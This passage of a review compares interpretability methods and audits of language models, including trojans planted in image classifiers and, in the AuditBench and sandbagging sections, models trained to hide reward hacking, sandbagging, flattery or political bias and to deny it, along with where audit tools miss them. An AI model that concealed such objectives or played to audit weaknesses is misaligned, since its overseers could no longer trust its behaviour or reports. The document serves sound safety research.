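Another way to look for errors is to repeat an analysis with a change that shouldn't matter. For attributions, the obvious change is to use a different method. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. For $n$ features whose ranks differ by $d_i$, this correlation is

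$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Suppose one method ranks five facts about a loan applicant from 1 to 5, and another gives the same facts the ranks 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4. The squared differences sum to 10, so the rank correlation is 0.5. An applicant who asked for the most important reason would get a different answer from each method.

The disagreement doesn't prove either answer false, because the two methods may make different assumptions. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct. But a bank that shows applicants only one ranking hides that another standard method would have given a different one.

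Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder by training it again with only the random seed changed, which gives it different starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the same activations of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features when their seeds differed. The language model was the same each time, so the differences came from the autoencoders. Researchers should therefore check that a feature reappears with another seed before claiming that the model has it.

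It may be better to compare groups of features than individual ones. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that the subspaces occupied by groups of features are reproducible even when single features are not. This would be like two surveyors mapping the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. If features behave like this, a claim about a group may hold up even when a claim about one of its features doesn't, though the group will often be harder to describe in words.

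The choice of dataset can mislead people too. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one dataset showed a clear pattern, but the top sentences from another dataset showed a different, equally clear pattern. Each dataset contains only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the top examples may share a feature that has little to do with what the neuron responds to in general.

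Researchers can guard against this by drawing examples from several datasets. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes a stricter routine of nine checks for studies that measure how neurons respond to a fixed set of prompts. Researchers should repeat the checks for every new model or set of prompts. Two are pass-or-fail tests of whether the result differs from what the arithmetic or the sampling would produce alone. The other seven measure how much the result depends on choices such as the number and length of the prompts, and researchers must report them whatever the outcome.

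### Faithfulness scores and the choice of ablation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating the activations outside it, which means overwriting them with values that should carry no useful information. If the output stays the same, they count the circuit as faithful. But the faithfulness score depends on which replacement values they choose.

The two-input network from the start shows how. Its hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and its output is $h_1 - 2h_2$. Suppose a researcher wrongly proposes that $h_1$ alone is the circuit and tests this by overwriting $h_2$ on the four inputs made of zeros and ones.

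| Replacement for $h_2$ | Outputs reproduced exactly | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 75% | 1 |
| Its average, 0.25 | 0% | 0.75 |
| Its value on a randomly chosen input | 62.5% on average | 1.5 on average |

The circuit scores best with zeros when the measure is exact matches, and best with the average when it is squared error. Real circuits show the same sensitivity. Hu and colleagues report that activation patching results can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and measure success. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that circuit faithfulness scores can shift considerably with seemingly minor changes to the ablation. A score therefore means little unless researchers say how they ablated the rest of the model, and a circuit that does well under several kinds of ablation deserves more confidence.

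Disabling part of a network can also change how the rest behaves. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which later parts of a language model partly compensated after researchers disabled some attention heads, so a part may be important even if disabling it has little effect. Neuroscientists found the opposite problem in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a bird's song, yet birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing evidently disturbed other circuits too, making the region look more necessary than it was.

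### False confidence and other risks

Barez and colleagues think the most insidious risk of mechanistic research may be false confidence. They imagine a safety team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, though one could exist in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state how much of the model they examined and limit their conclusions to that part, for example by saying they found no such circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

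Testing whether an explanation reflects the model is harder when researchers study a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder may reproduce the model's activations through different computations from the model's own. If so, researchers who find no dangerous mechanism in the autoencoder have learned little about the model.

Even careful explanations of a network can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account. Science should work this way, with each team able to build on the precise claims of the one before. But someone who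 relied on the first explanation in 2023 would have had no warning that it was incomplete, and these networks were far simpler than a commercial language model.

Methods that explain outputs also create false confidence when people think a precise number measures something it doesn't. But it is fairly obvious from a list of five attributions, and less so from a circuit diagram, that nobody has inspected the inside of the model.

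Both kinds of tool can also fail without warning once in use. Barez and colleagues mention steering vectors, directions that developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A steering vector can stop working on a new kind of input without producing an error message. Attribution failures can also go unnoticed when inputs no longer resemble the training data, because the scores still sum to the right total.

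Interested parties can game explanations of either kind, so people who rely on them need an independent check. People can also misuse knowledge of a model's internals. Barez and colleagues treat this risk as a reason to disclose findings responsibly rather than to restrict the research.

Interpretability research might also help developers build more powerful networks. Barez and colleagues list four classes of risk (false confidence, failure in deployment, misuse, and the diversion of resources from other work), but not this one. Explaining outputs can have a similar effect on a small scale. Someone who learned from LIME that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" could remove the word and get a better classifier. A full account of how a large model reasons would presumably help its developers much more. The size of this risk depends on how well mechanistic research succeeds, so anyone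 who expects a deep understanding of models to bring large safety benefits should take the risk seriously too.

### Which errors are easier to detect

Errors are usually easier to detect in attributions than in mechanistic accounts. People read an attribution as a claim about how the inputs affected the output, and anyone who can run the model can test that claim by changing an input. Randomisation tests are also quicker for attributions, because redrawing a gradient map for a network with random weights takes seconds, whereas Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a data-centre chip to train each autoencoder. A mechanistic account can also go wrong in more places, including the dictionary, the labels and the links between features.

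MI has an advantage in testing claims about intermediate steps because researchers can intervene on a model's internals. Changing the prompt can show that Claude knows the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it gives little evidence that Claude works out "Texas" on the way to "Austin". Anthropic tested that step directly by replacing Texas features with California ones. Such a result is most convincing when researchers work out beforehand where an effect should appear and what should stay the same, as Hu and colleagues advise. It would be even more convincing if the same edit failed with an autoencoder whose features were kept close to random directions, since Korznikov and colleagues showed that such features can also support successful edits.

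Interventions help much less with claims that something is absent, because researchers cannot switch off a pathway they haven't found. They can ablate everything outside a known circuit, but that tests only whether the circuit is enough for the inputs they tried. Running the model on more inputs still leaves others untested. A safety inspector mostly needs claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden route to a harmful action. MI's advantage in testing is therefore smallest for the claims that matter most to Kästner and Crook's argument from safety.

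## Experiments with faults planted in advance

An inspector who finds nothing wrong with a model cannot tell whether the model is sound or the method missed something. Researchers can measure how often a method misses faults by planting them. They train a network to misbehave in a known way, give it to people or programs that don't know what the fault is, and count how often each method leads to the right answer. This is probably the fairest test of a method's benefits, because a plausible but false explanation counts as a failure, and very different methods can attempt the same task. But faults that arise by accident may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

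### A hospital tag on an X-ray

LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" because the word appeared in the post and was obviously unrelated to religion. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations also expose a misleading cue that the user does not already suspect.

They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after altering some of the images. In one version, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, so a network could recognise that age group by the tag alone. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a cue $c$, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and required

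$$\Pr\big[f(x + c) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big] > 0.85,$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $j$ is the class linked to the cue. For a normal model, this probability had to be below 0.1 for every cue and class.

When the tag was in the image, all four attribution methods tended to highlight it. The faulty model's maps for hand X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from a normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a user could easily and wrongly conclude that this model relied on the tag too. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

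If a user's images all lack the hospital tag, no map can highlight it. On such images, the maps from the faulty and normal models had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which Adebayo and colleagues would normally call weak. Training the models separately might be enough to cause this difference. In any case, a user with one model has no normal model to compare it with, and an odd map of a hand would not lead them to suspect a hospital tag.

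The same team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. Other participants saw saliency maps, influential training images, or concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names. Their median was 3 without a warning about misleading cues. With a warning, the median fell to 2 only among people who saw concept scores. The explanations made people more hesitant, but unwarned participants only moved to the middle of the scale, and those who saw training images also gave a sound classifier a 3. Concept scores can only reveal a cue that somebody has thought of.

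*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, contrary to the general verdict, that some explanation methods may detect unsuspected cues. It proposes a score for comparing every type of explanation on that task.

### Twelve trojans and a competition

A trojan is a planted rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong output whenever a trigger appears in the input. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Four were triggered by a small pasted patch, such as a smiley face, and four by a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were triggered by an ordinary object, so a photograph containing a fork could be classified as a cicada. The team altered or relabelled only about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style, and one in 1,500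 for each object. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, so testing on an ordinary set of images would have given little sign of the trojans. The patch and style triggers worked at least 82% of the time, and the object triggers between 31% and 43%.

The team gave sixteen attribution methods a large advantage by running them on images that already contained a trigger patch. Most still struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector.

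Feature synthesis tools start from a label, here the trojan's wrong label, and produce pictures that make the network more likely to output that label, so they need no images containing the trigger. For each of nine such tools, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. They did slightly better with pictures from all nine tools combined than with any single tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool helped people identify the styles.

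Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more than attribution with less information. The comparison is a little unfair, because they scored attribution by how well its maps matched the patch but scored synthesis by people's answers. Someone who saw a rough heatmap over a smiley face might well have named the trigger. But the heatmap requires a picture that contains the smiley face, and a developer who had such a picture would probably notice the wrong label without the heatmap.

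To test looking inside the network, the team found the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most raised the score for the trojan's label, and generated a picture for each. People did worse with these pictures than with ones made for the output itself, probably because several neurons together usually represent a trigger and pictures of single neurons show many irrelevant things. This counts against studying neurons one by one, which mechanistic researchers have since tried to avoid by using sparse autoencoders.

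*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports how other researchers did on the same network. One entry beat the 49% record. Entrants also had to name the triggers of four secret trojans without a list of options. Two of the five entries named all four objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two named three, and one named only the spoon. The entrants' methods still failed on style triggers.

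Both entries with perfect scores compared the faulty network with a clean one. One ranked words by how much more strongly the faulty network responded to them, and the other looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. A developer whose network has an accidental bug rarely has a similar network without the bug, and may not know which wrong label to start from.

### Language models trained to hide something

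In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but four attempts are too few to rank the tools the teams used, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

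In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a single team of investigators to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Access to outputs alone was not enough. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising when the researchers tried them after the game, but by then everyone knew which models were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results are not strong evidence that the tools would have worked during the game.

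For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 fictional documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, either by showing them good replies to probing questions or by doing that and also penalising replies that gave the behaviour away. Applying the four combinations of training to each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

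The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The team ran 16 audits for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 in total.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Successful audits |
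|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three, without generated prompts | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's side of a conversation. In prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the model's reply. "Generated prompts" means that a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the responses. None of these methods requires access to the model's weights or activations, but text completion and user sampling require control over the raw text the model receives, which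 a public chat window doesn't give.

The five tools that used internals were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens applies the model's final step for choosing words to an activation from an earlier layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. For models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

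Results varied widely between behaviours. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent found it in 14 audits with activation oracles, but text completion and prefilling with generated prompts each reached 15 without access to internals. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No tool that used internals helped the agent find this one, but user sampling with generated prompts succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on two of the models. When these models wrote the user's messages, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which pointed the agent to the behaviour.

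The design favoured prompting to some extent. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools returned results for a fixed set of 50 prompts, while the agent could use a hint to steer which prompts were generated. The autoencoders also came from the standard version of Llama, so they may have had no feature for what the model learned when the faults were planted. The tools gave the agent readings or altered responses, but no way to trace a circuit. Kästner and Crook recommend a coordinated series of experiments, which the agent didn't carry out, so they would say that this tests only some instruments of mechanistic research. The tools didn't include feature attribution either, so the results compare reading internals with clever prompting.

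Success rates also show how much an audit that finds nothing should reassure anyone. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden fault, and $s$ the probability that the audit finds it if it is there. If the investigator never mistakes a sound model for a faulty one, then

$$\Pr(\text{fault} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

Starting from $p = 10\%$, an audit with the best tool ($s = 58\%$) that finds nothing lowers the probability to 4.5%. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models to audit, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against admitting their faults. At that rate, the probability falls only to 8%. These figures are optimistic, because AuditBench has no fault-free models on which to measure false alarms, and the agent did not have to say which of its ten guesses was right.

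### Evidence that the investigator did not use

A tool can find good evidence and still not help the person or program using it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They noticed it because they had also checked separately whether each tool's output contained strong evidence for the planted behaviour.

In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway. The generated prompts did so well largely because the agent didn't have to make these choices itself.

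Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these claims. After reading summaries of Petri's conversations, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as usual. In half of these audits, it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it would rarely have raised otherwise.

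The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the tests' expected answers. The autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Recognising evidence for a known fault is much easier than thinking of the fault in the first place, so a researcher who already knows the answer will tend to overrate a tool.

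A better investigator might narrow this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even for 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect tool design to matter less as agents improve. But better agents would presumably also ask better questions in ordinary chat, which would raise the score the other tools have to beat.

### Planted and accidental faults

Developers who audit a model before release don't know in advance which faults it has, so they need to know whether methods that find planted faults also find faults that nobody planted. There is good reason to think planted faults are often too easy to find. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response.

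*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes language models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When the word was "smile", the logit lens gave it a high probability around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues later studied models of this kind and found that one training method had biased their activations towards the secret, which made tools that read internals unrealistically effective.

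Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces of the extra training in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model on text unrelated to the planted behaviour. The difference alone revealed the subject of the extra training, and an agent that could see it did much better than one limited to prompting. Minder and colleagues consider the signal artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and would leave weaker, more scattered traces. They advise researchers to mix as much unrelated data as possible into the training that plants the behaviour.

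But planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that make the fault harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again by training on pairs of better and worse replies, which did less damage. Where the new version recovered more of the original's general knowledge and conversational ability, the logit lens also tended to get better at revealing the rule. In another set of 19 models, the logit lens's performance correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. These are only correlations, reported mainly for one tool, so they don't yet establish how much damaged models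 have distorted earlier comparisons.

Wang and colleagues also advise against adding conversational data indiscriminately, which is in tension with Minder and colleagues' advice. They instead propose averaging the weights of the altered and original models, $W = (1-q)W_{\text{original}} + qW_{\text{altered}}$, with $q$ between 0 and 1 chosen to keep the fault while otherwise changing the original model as little as possible.

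The AuditBench researchers found an accidental fault in their own models. A language model that scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for anything odd found that some models went on writing after their reply and made up the user's next message. Reading the outputs and then the training data was enough to trace this to a mistake in the data for the stronger training against admissions, where 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the fault's rate on a test designed to provoke it fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

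In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI agent picked out unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars and needs no access to the model's internals.

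They then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. Another agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Researchers had used all three successfully in audits of planted faults, but here none of them improved on reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after another AI had spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link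 in only 0.6% of cases.

This weakens the case for using these tools on accidental faults, but the task also differed from an audit. In AuditBench, the autoencoder helped by giving the agent the idea to ask about AI regulation. In their test, Karvonen and colleagues named the behaviour and its possible cause in the question, so a tool could not help the agent work out where to look. They also excluded activation patching and steering, because an agent that could intervene might have run something close to the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

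## Experiments against cheaper methods, and the strategies drawn from them

A tool can work as intended and still be a poor choice if a simpler method does the job better. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, agents that consulted interpretability tools did no better than agents that just read the conversation. Other researchers have compared interpretability tools with simpler methods for steering a model's output, detecting what a text contains, and locating the parts of a model that perform a task. Sparse autoencoders did worse in most of the comparisons published in early 2025, and at least one leading group changed its plans as a result.

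### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared fifteen methods on two tasks. In concept detection, a method scores how strongly a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, is present in a passage. In steering, it tries to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. The team tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. Methods that learn from labelled data had 144 examples per concept. The detection test included deliberately confusing passages that used a related word in a different sense.

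One of the simplest methods, difference in means, averages the model's activations $h$ over the examples with the concept ($H^+$) and over those without it ($H^-$), and subtracts:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h.$$

To detect the concept in a new text, one computes $h \cdot w$ for each token. To steer, one adds $\alpha w$ to the activations, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works the same way, except that $w$ is the direction of a feature in the SAE's dictionary.

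A language model graded each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any grade is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that includes the concept only partly gets 1.5, and one that leaves it out gets nothing. For detection, the table gives the probability that a method scores a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

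| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
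| Input times gradient | 0.246 | – |

In steering, prompting, which means putting an instruction to include the concept before the user's request, scored more than five times as high as the autoencoders. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, came second in this table. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns a single direction for both tasks.

The autoencoders' poor result in detection came mostly from their labels. When the researchers used the training examples to pick a feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature usually existed. But counting words did almost as well, which suggests that many of the passages contained words that made the concept obvious. Picking features this way didn't improve steering at all. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automated labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas.

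AxBench also argues that supervised directions are cheaper than autoencoders. ReFT-r1 costs about 0.8 cents per concept, or about 130 dollars for 16,000 concepts. Gemma Scope's autoencoders cost about 50 dollars each in computing, by the earlier estimate of 105,000 dollars for more than 2,000 of them. The supervised method therefore saves money for someone who wants a few concepts, but perhaps not for someone who wants a whole dictionary. It also needs a list of concepts, which AxBench took from an autoencoder's labels.

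Two feature attribution methods, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method, did worst of all, scoring below the level of guessing. This is weak evidence of how well they explain outputs, because Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations and treated each token's attribution as a sign that the concept was present. Reversing the order of the scores from the simpler method would turn its 0.246 into 0.754, better than the autoencoder features chosen by label, so the scores did carry information. LIME and SHAP were not among the fifteen methods. The methods that beat autoencoders were prompting, fine-tuning and simple directions in the model's activations, and the last two need access to the model's internals, as an autoencoder does.

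### Better features and better steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the AxBench team had steered with the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes, and few do both. One feature in Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature for hair in a later layer led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

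To find features of the second kind, they use the logit lens to list the words a feature should promote. They amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at the listed word that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that word has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ words, the feature's output score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

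caused by the amplification. This takes about one run of the model per feature.

Using only high-scoring features, autoencoders scored 0.546 and 0.470 on AxBench's two layers of Gemma 2 9B, up from the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. The new scores are about half of the 1.075 and 1.072 that prompting had achieved. Feature selection explains only part of the improvement, because the new set-up scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. In the later layer, three quarters of the improvement came from other changes.

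Selecting features also limits which concepts the method can steer towards. In a wider sample, a threshold ten times more lenient than the one used for these scores still removed about 60% of features. Anyone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature was removed needs another method, such as prompting, which can be tried with any concept one can describe.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and matched each tag with the features active in posts with that tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as high as LoRA had on AxBench, but still below prompting. The comparison with LoRA's AxBench score favors the autoencoders, because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many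 of AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored higher with them.

They think prompting may be an unfair standard, since developers train models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter if the aim is to control a model, because a developer can use whatever works. Steering is also used to check whether a label describes what a feature does, and a feature doesn't have to beat a prompt for that. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research than in production. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual practice of choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour gives worse steering than is possible, and suggests adding features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe.

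Steering has improved more when researchers trained the direction specifically for steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained directions so that adding one to the activations makes an answer with the concept more likely than an ordinary answer, and removing it does the opposite. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. When used to suppress a concept, the method also withstood jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) that defeated written instructions. AxBench's main scores don't measure this advantage.

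Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, first studied how a prompt changes a model's activations. They found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while most steering methods add the same vector everywhere. Their method lets the strength depend on the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot u + b)\,z.$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, and the learned values $u$ and $b$ determine how much of it each token receives. They trained all three to imitate successful prompts, and report that the best versions compare favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of steering a model's persona.

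If that result holds up, trained steering has caught up with prompting on AxBench, while autoencoders remain well behind. The result also shows that studying a model's internals can improve a practical tool without a dictionary of features or a circuit. But the method needs a working prompt to imitate, so it takes more effort than the prompt alone. The method makes the most sense where a prompt works but an attacker could override it.

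### Probes with and without autoencoders

Autoencoders face a harder test when compared with ordinary probes at detection. Their features are calculated from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. They could still make the relevant pattern easier to learn from few or poor examples. A probe on raw activations in Gemma 2 9B has to learn weights for 3,584 numbers, while one or two features might already represent the concept.

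Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods on the raw activations. Two of the researchers had helped build Gemma Scope, which supplied the autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want the SAE probes to do poorly.

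With so many methods and tasks, some SAE probe will win somewhere by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and uses it on new data, and they tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes.

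The more difficult conditions were supposed to favour autoencoders. The team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabelled up to half the examples. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these tests. They also tended to do worse when the new data was of a different kind from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 on the same scale as AxBench's detection test. Its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

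An earlier Anthropic study had reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an explanation and found that the size of the advantage depended heavily on the baseline. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token of the text. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token and the baselines still used only the last. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use every token too, so the second comparison alone would have overstated the advantage of SAE probes.

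The autoencoders did help the researchers find faults in their data. In a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature's predictions repeatedly differed from the labels and were often correct. A vote among three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences, whereas human judges in an earlier study had disagreed with only 13% of the labels. In another dataset, a punctuation feature separated human from AI writing, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers later confirmed that ordinary logistic regression could have led to both discoveries. Still, an autoencoder with published labels for its features makes such patterns easier to notice and can show several at once.

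In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. AI Frontiers reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline, a linear probe on the raw activations. The probe also performed better on kinds of request that were missing from the training data, which matters for a safety filter because attackers keep inventing new ones. The team said it would give autoencoder research a lower priority. It still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, which makes sense if the tools help researchers think of hypotheses even when they make poor detectors.

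### Locating circuits and variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues designed the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025) to test whether a tool finds the right mechanism, which steering and detection don't test. It uses five language models and four tasks, including arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

The benchmark's section on circuits has methods rank a model's components and connections by importance, then measures how well the model performs with only the top-ranked ones. Methods that estimate importance from gradients did well, as did methods that learn which connections to keep. Some of the gradient methods average the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients does, but they score connections inside the network instead of input features. The mathematics of attribution therefore works well as a search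 tool for mechanistic research, even if it has limits as a way to explain outputs to users.

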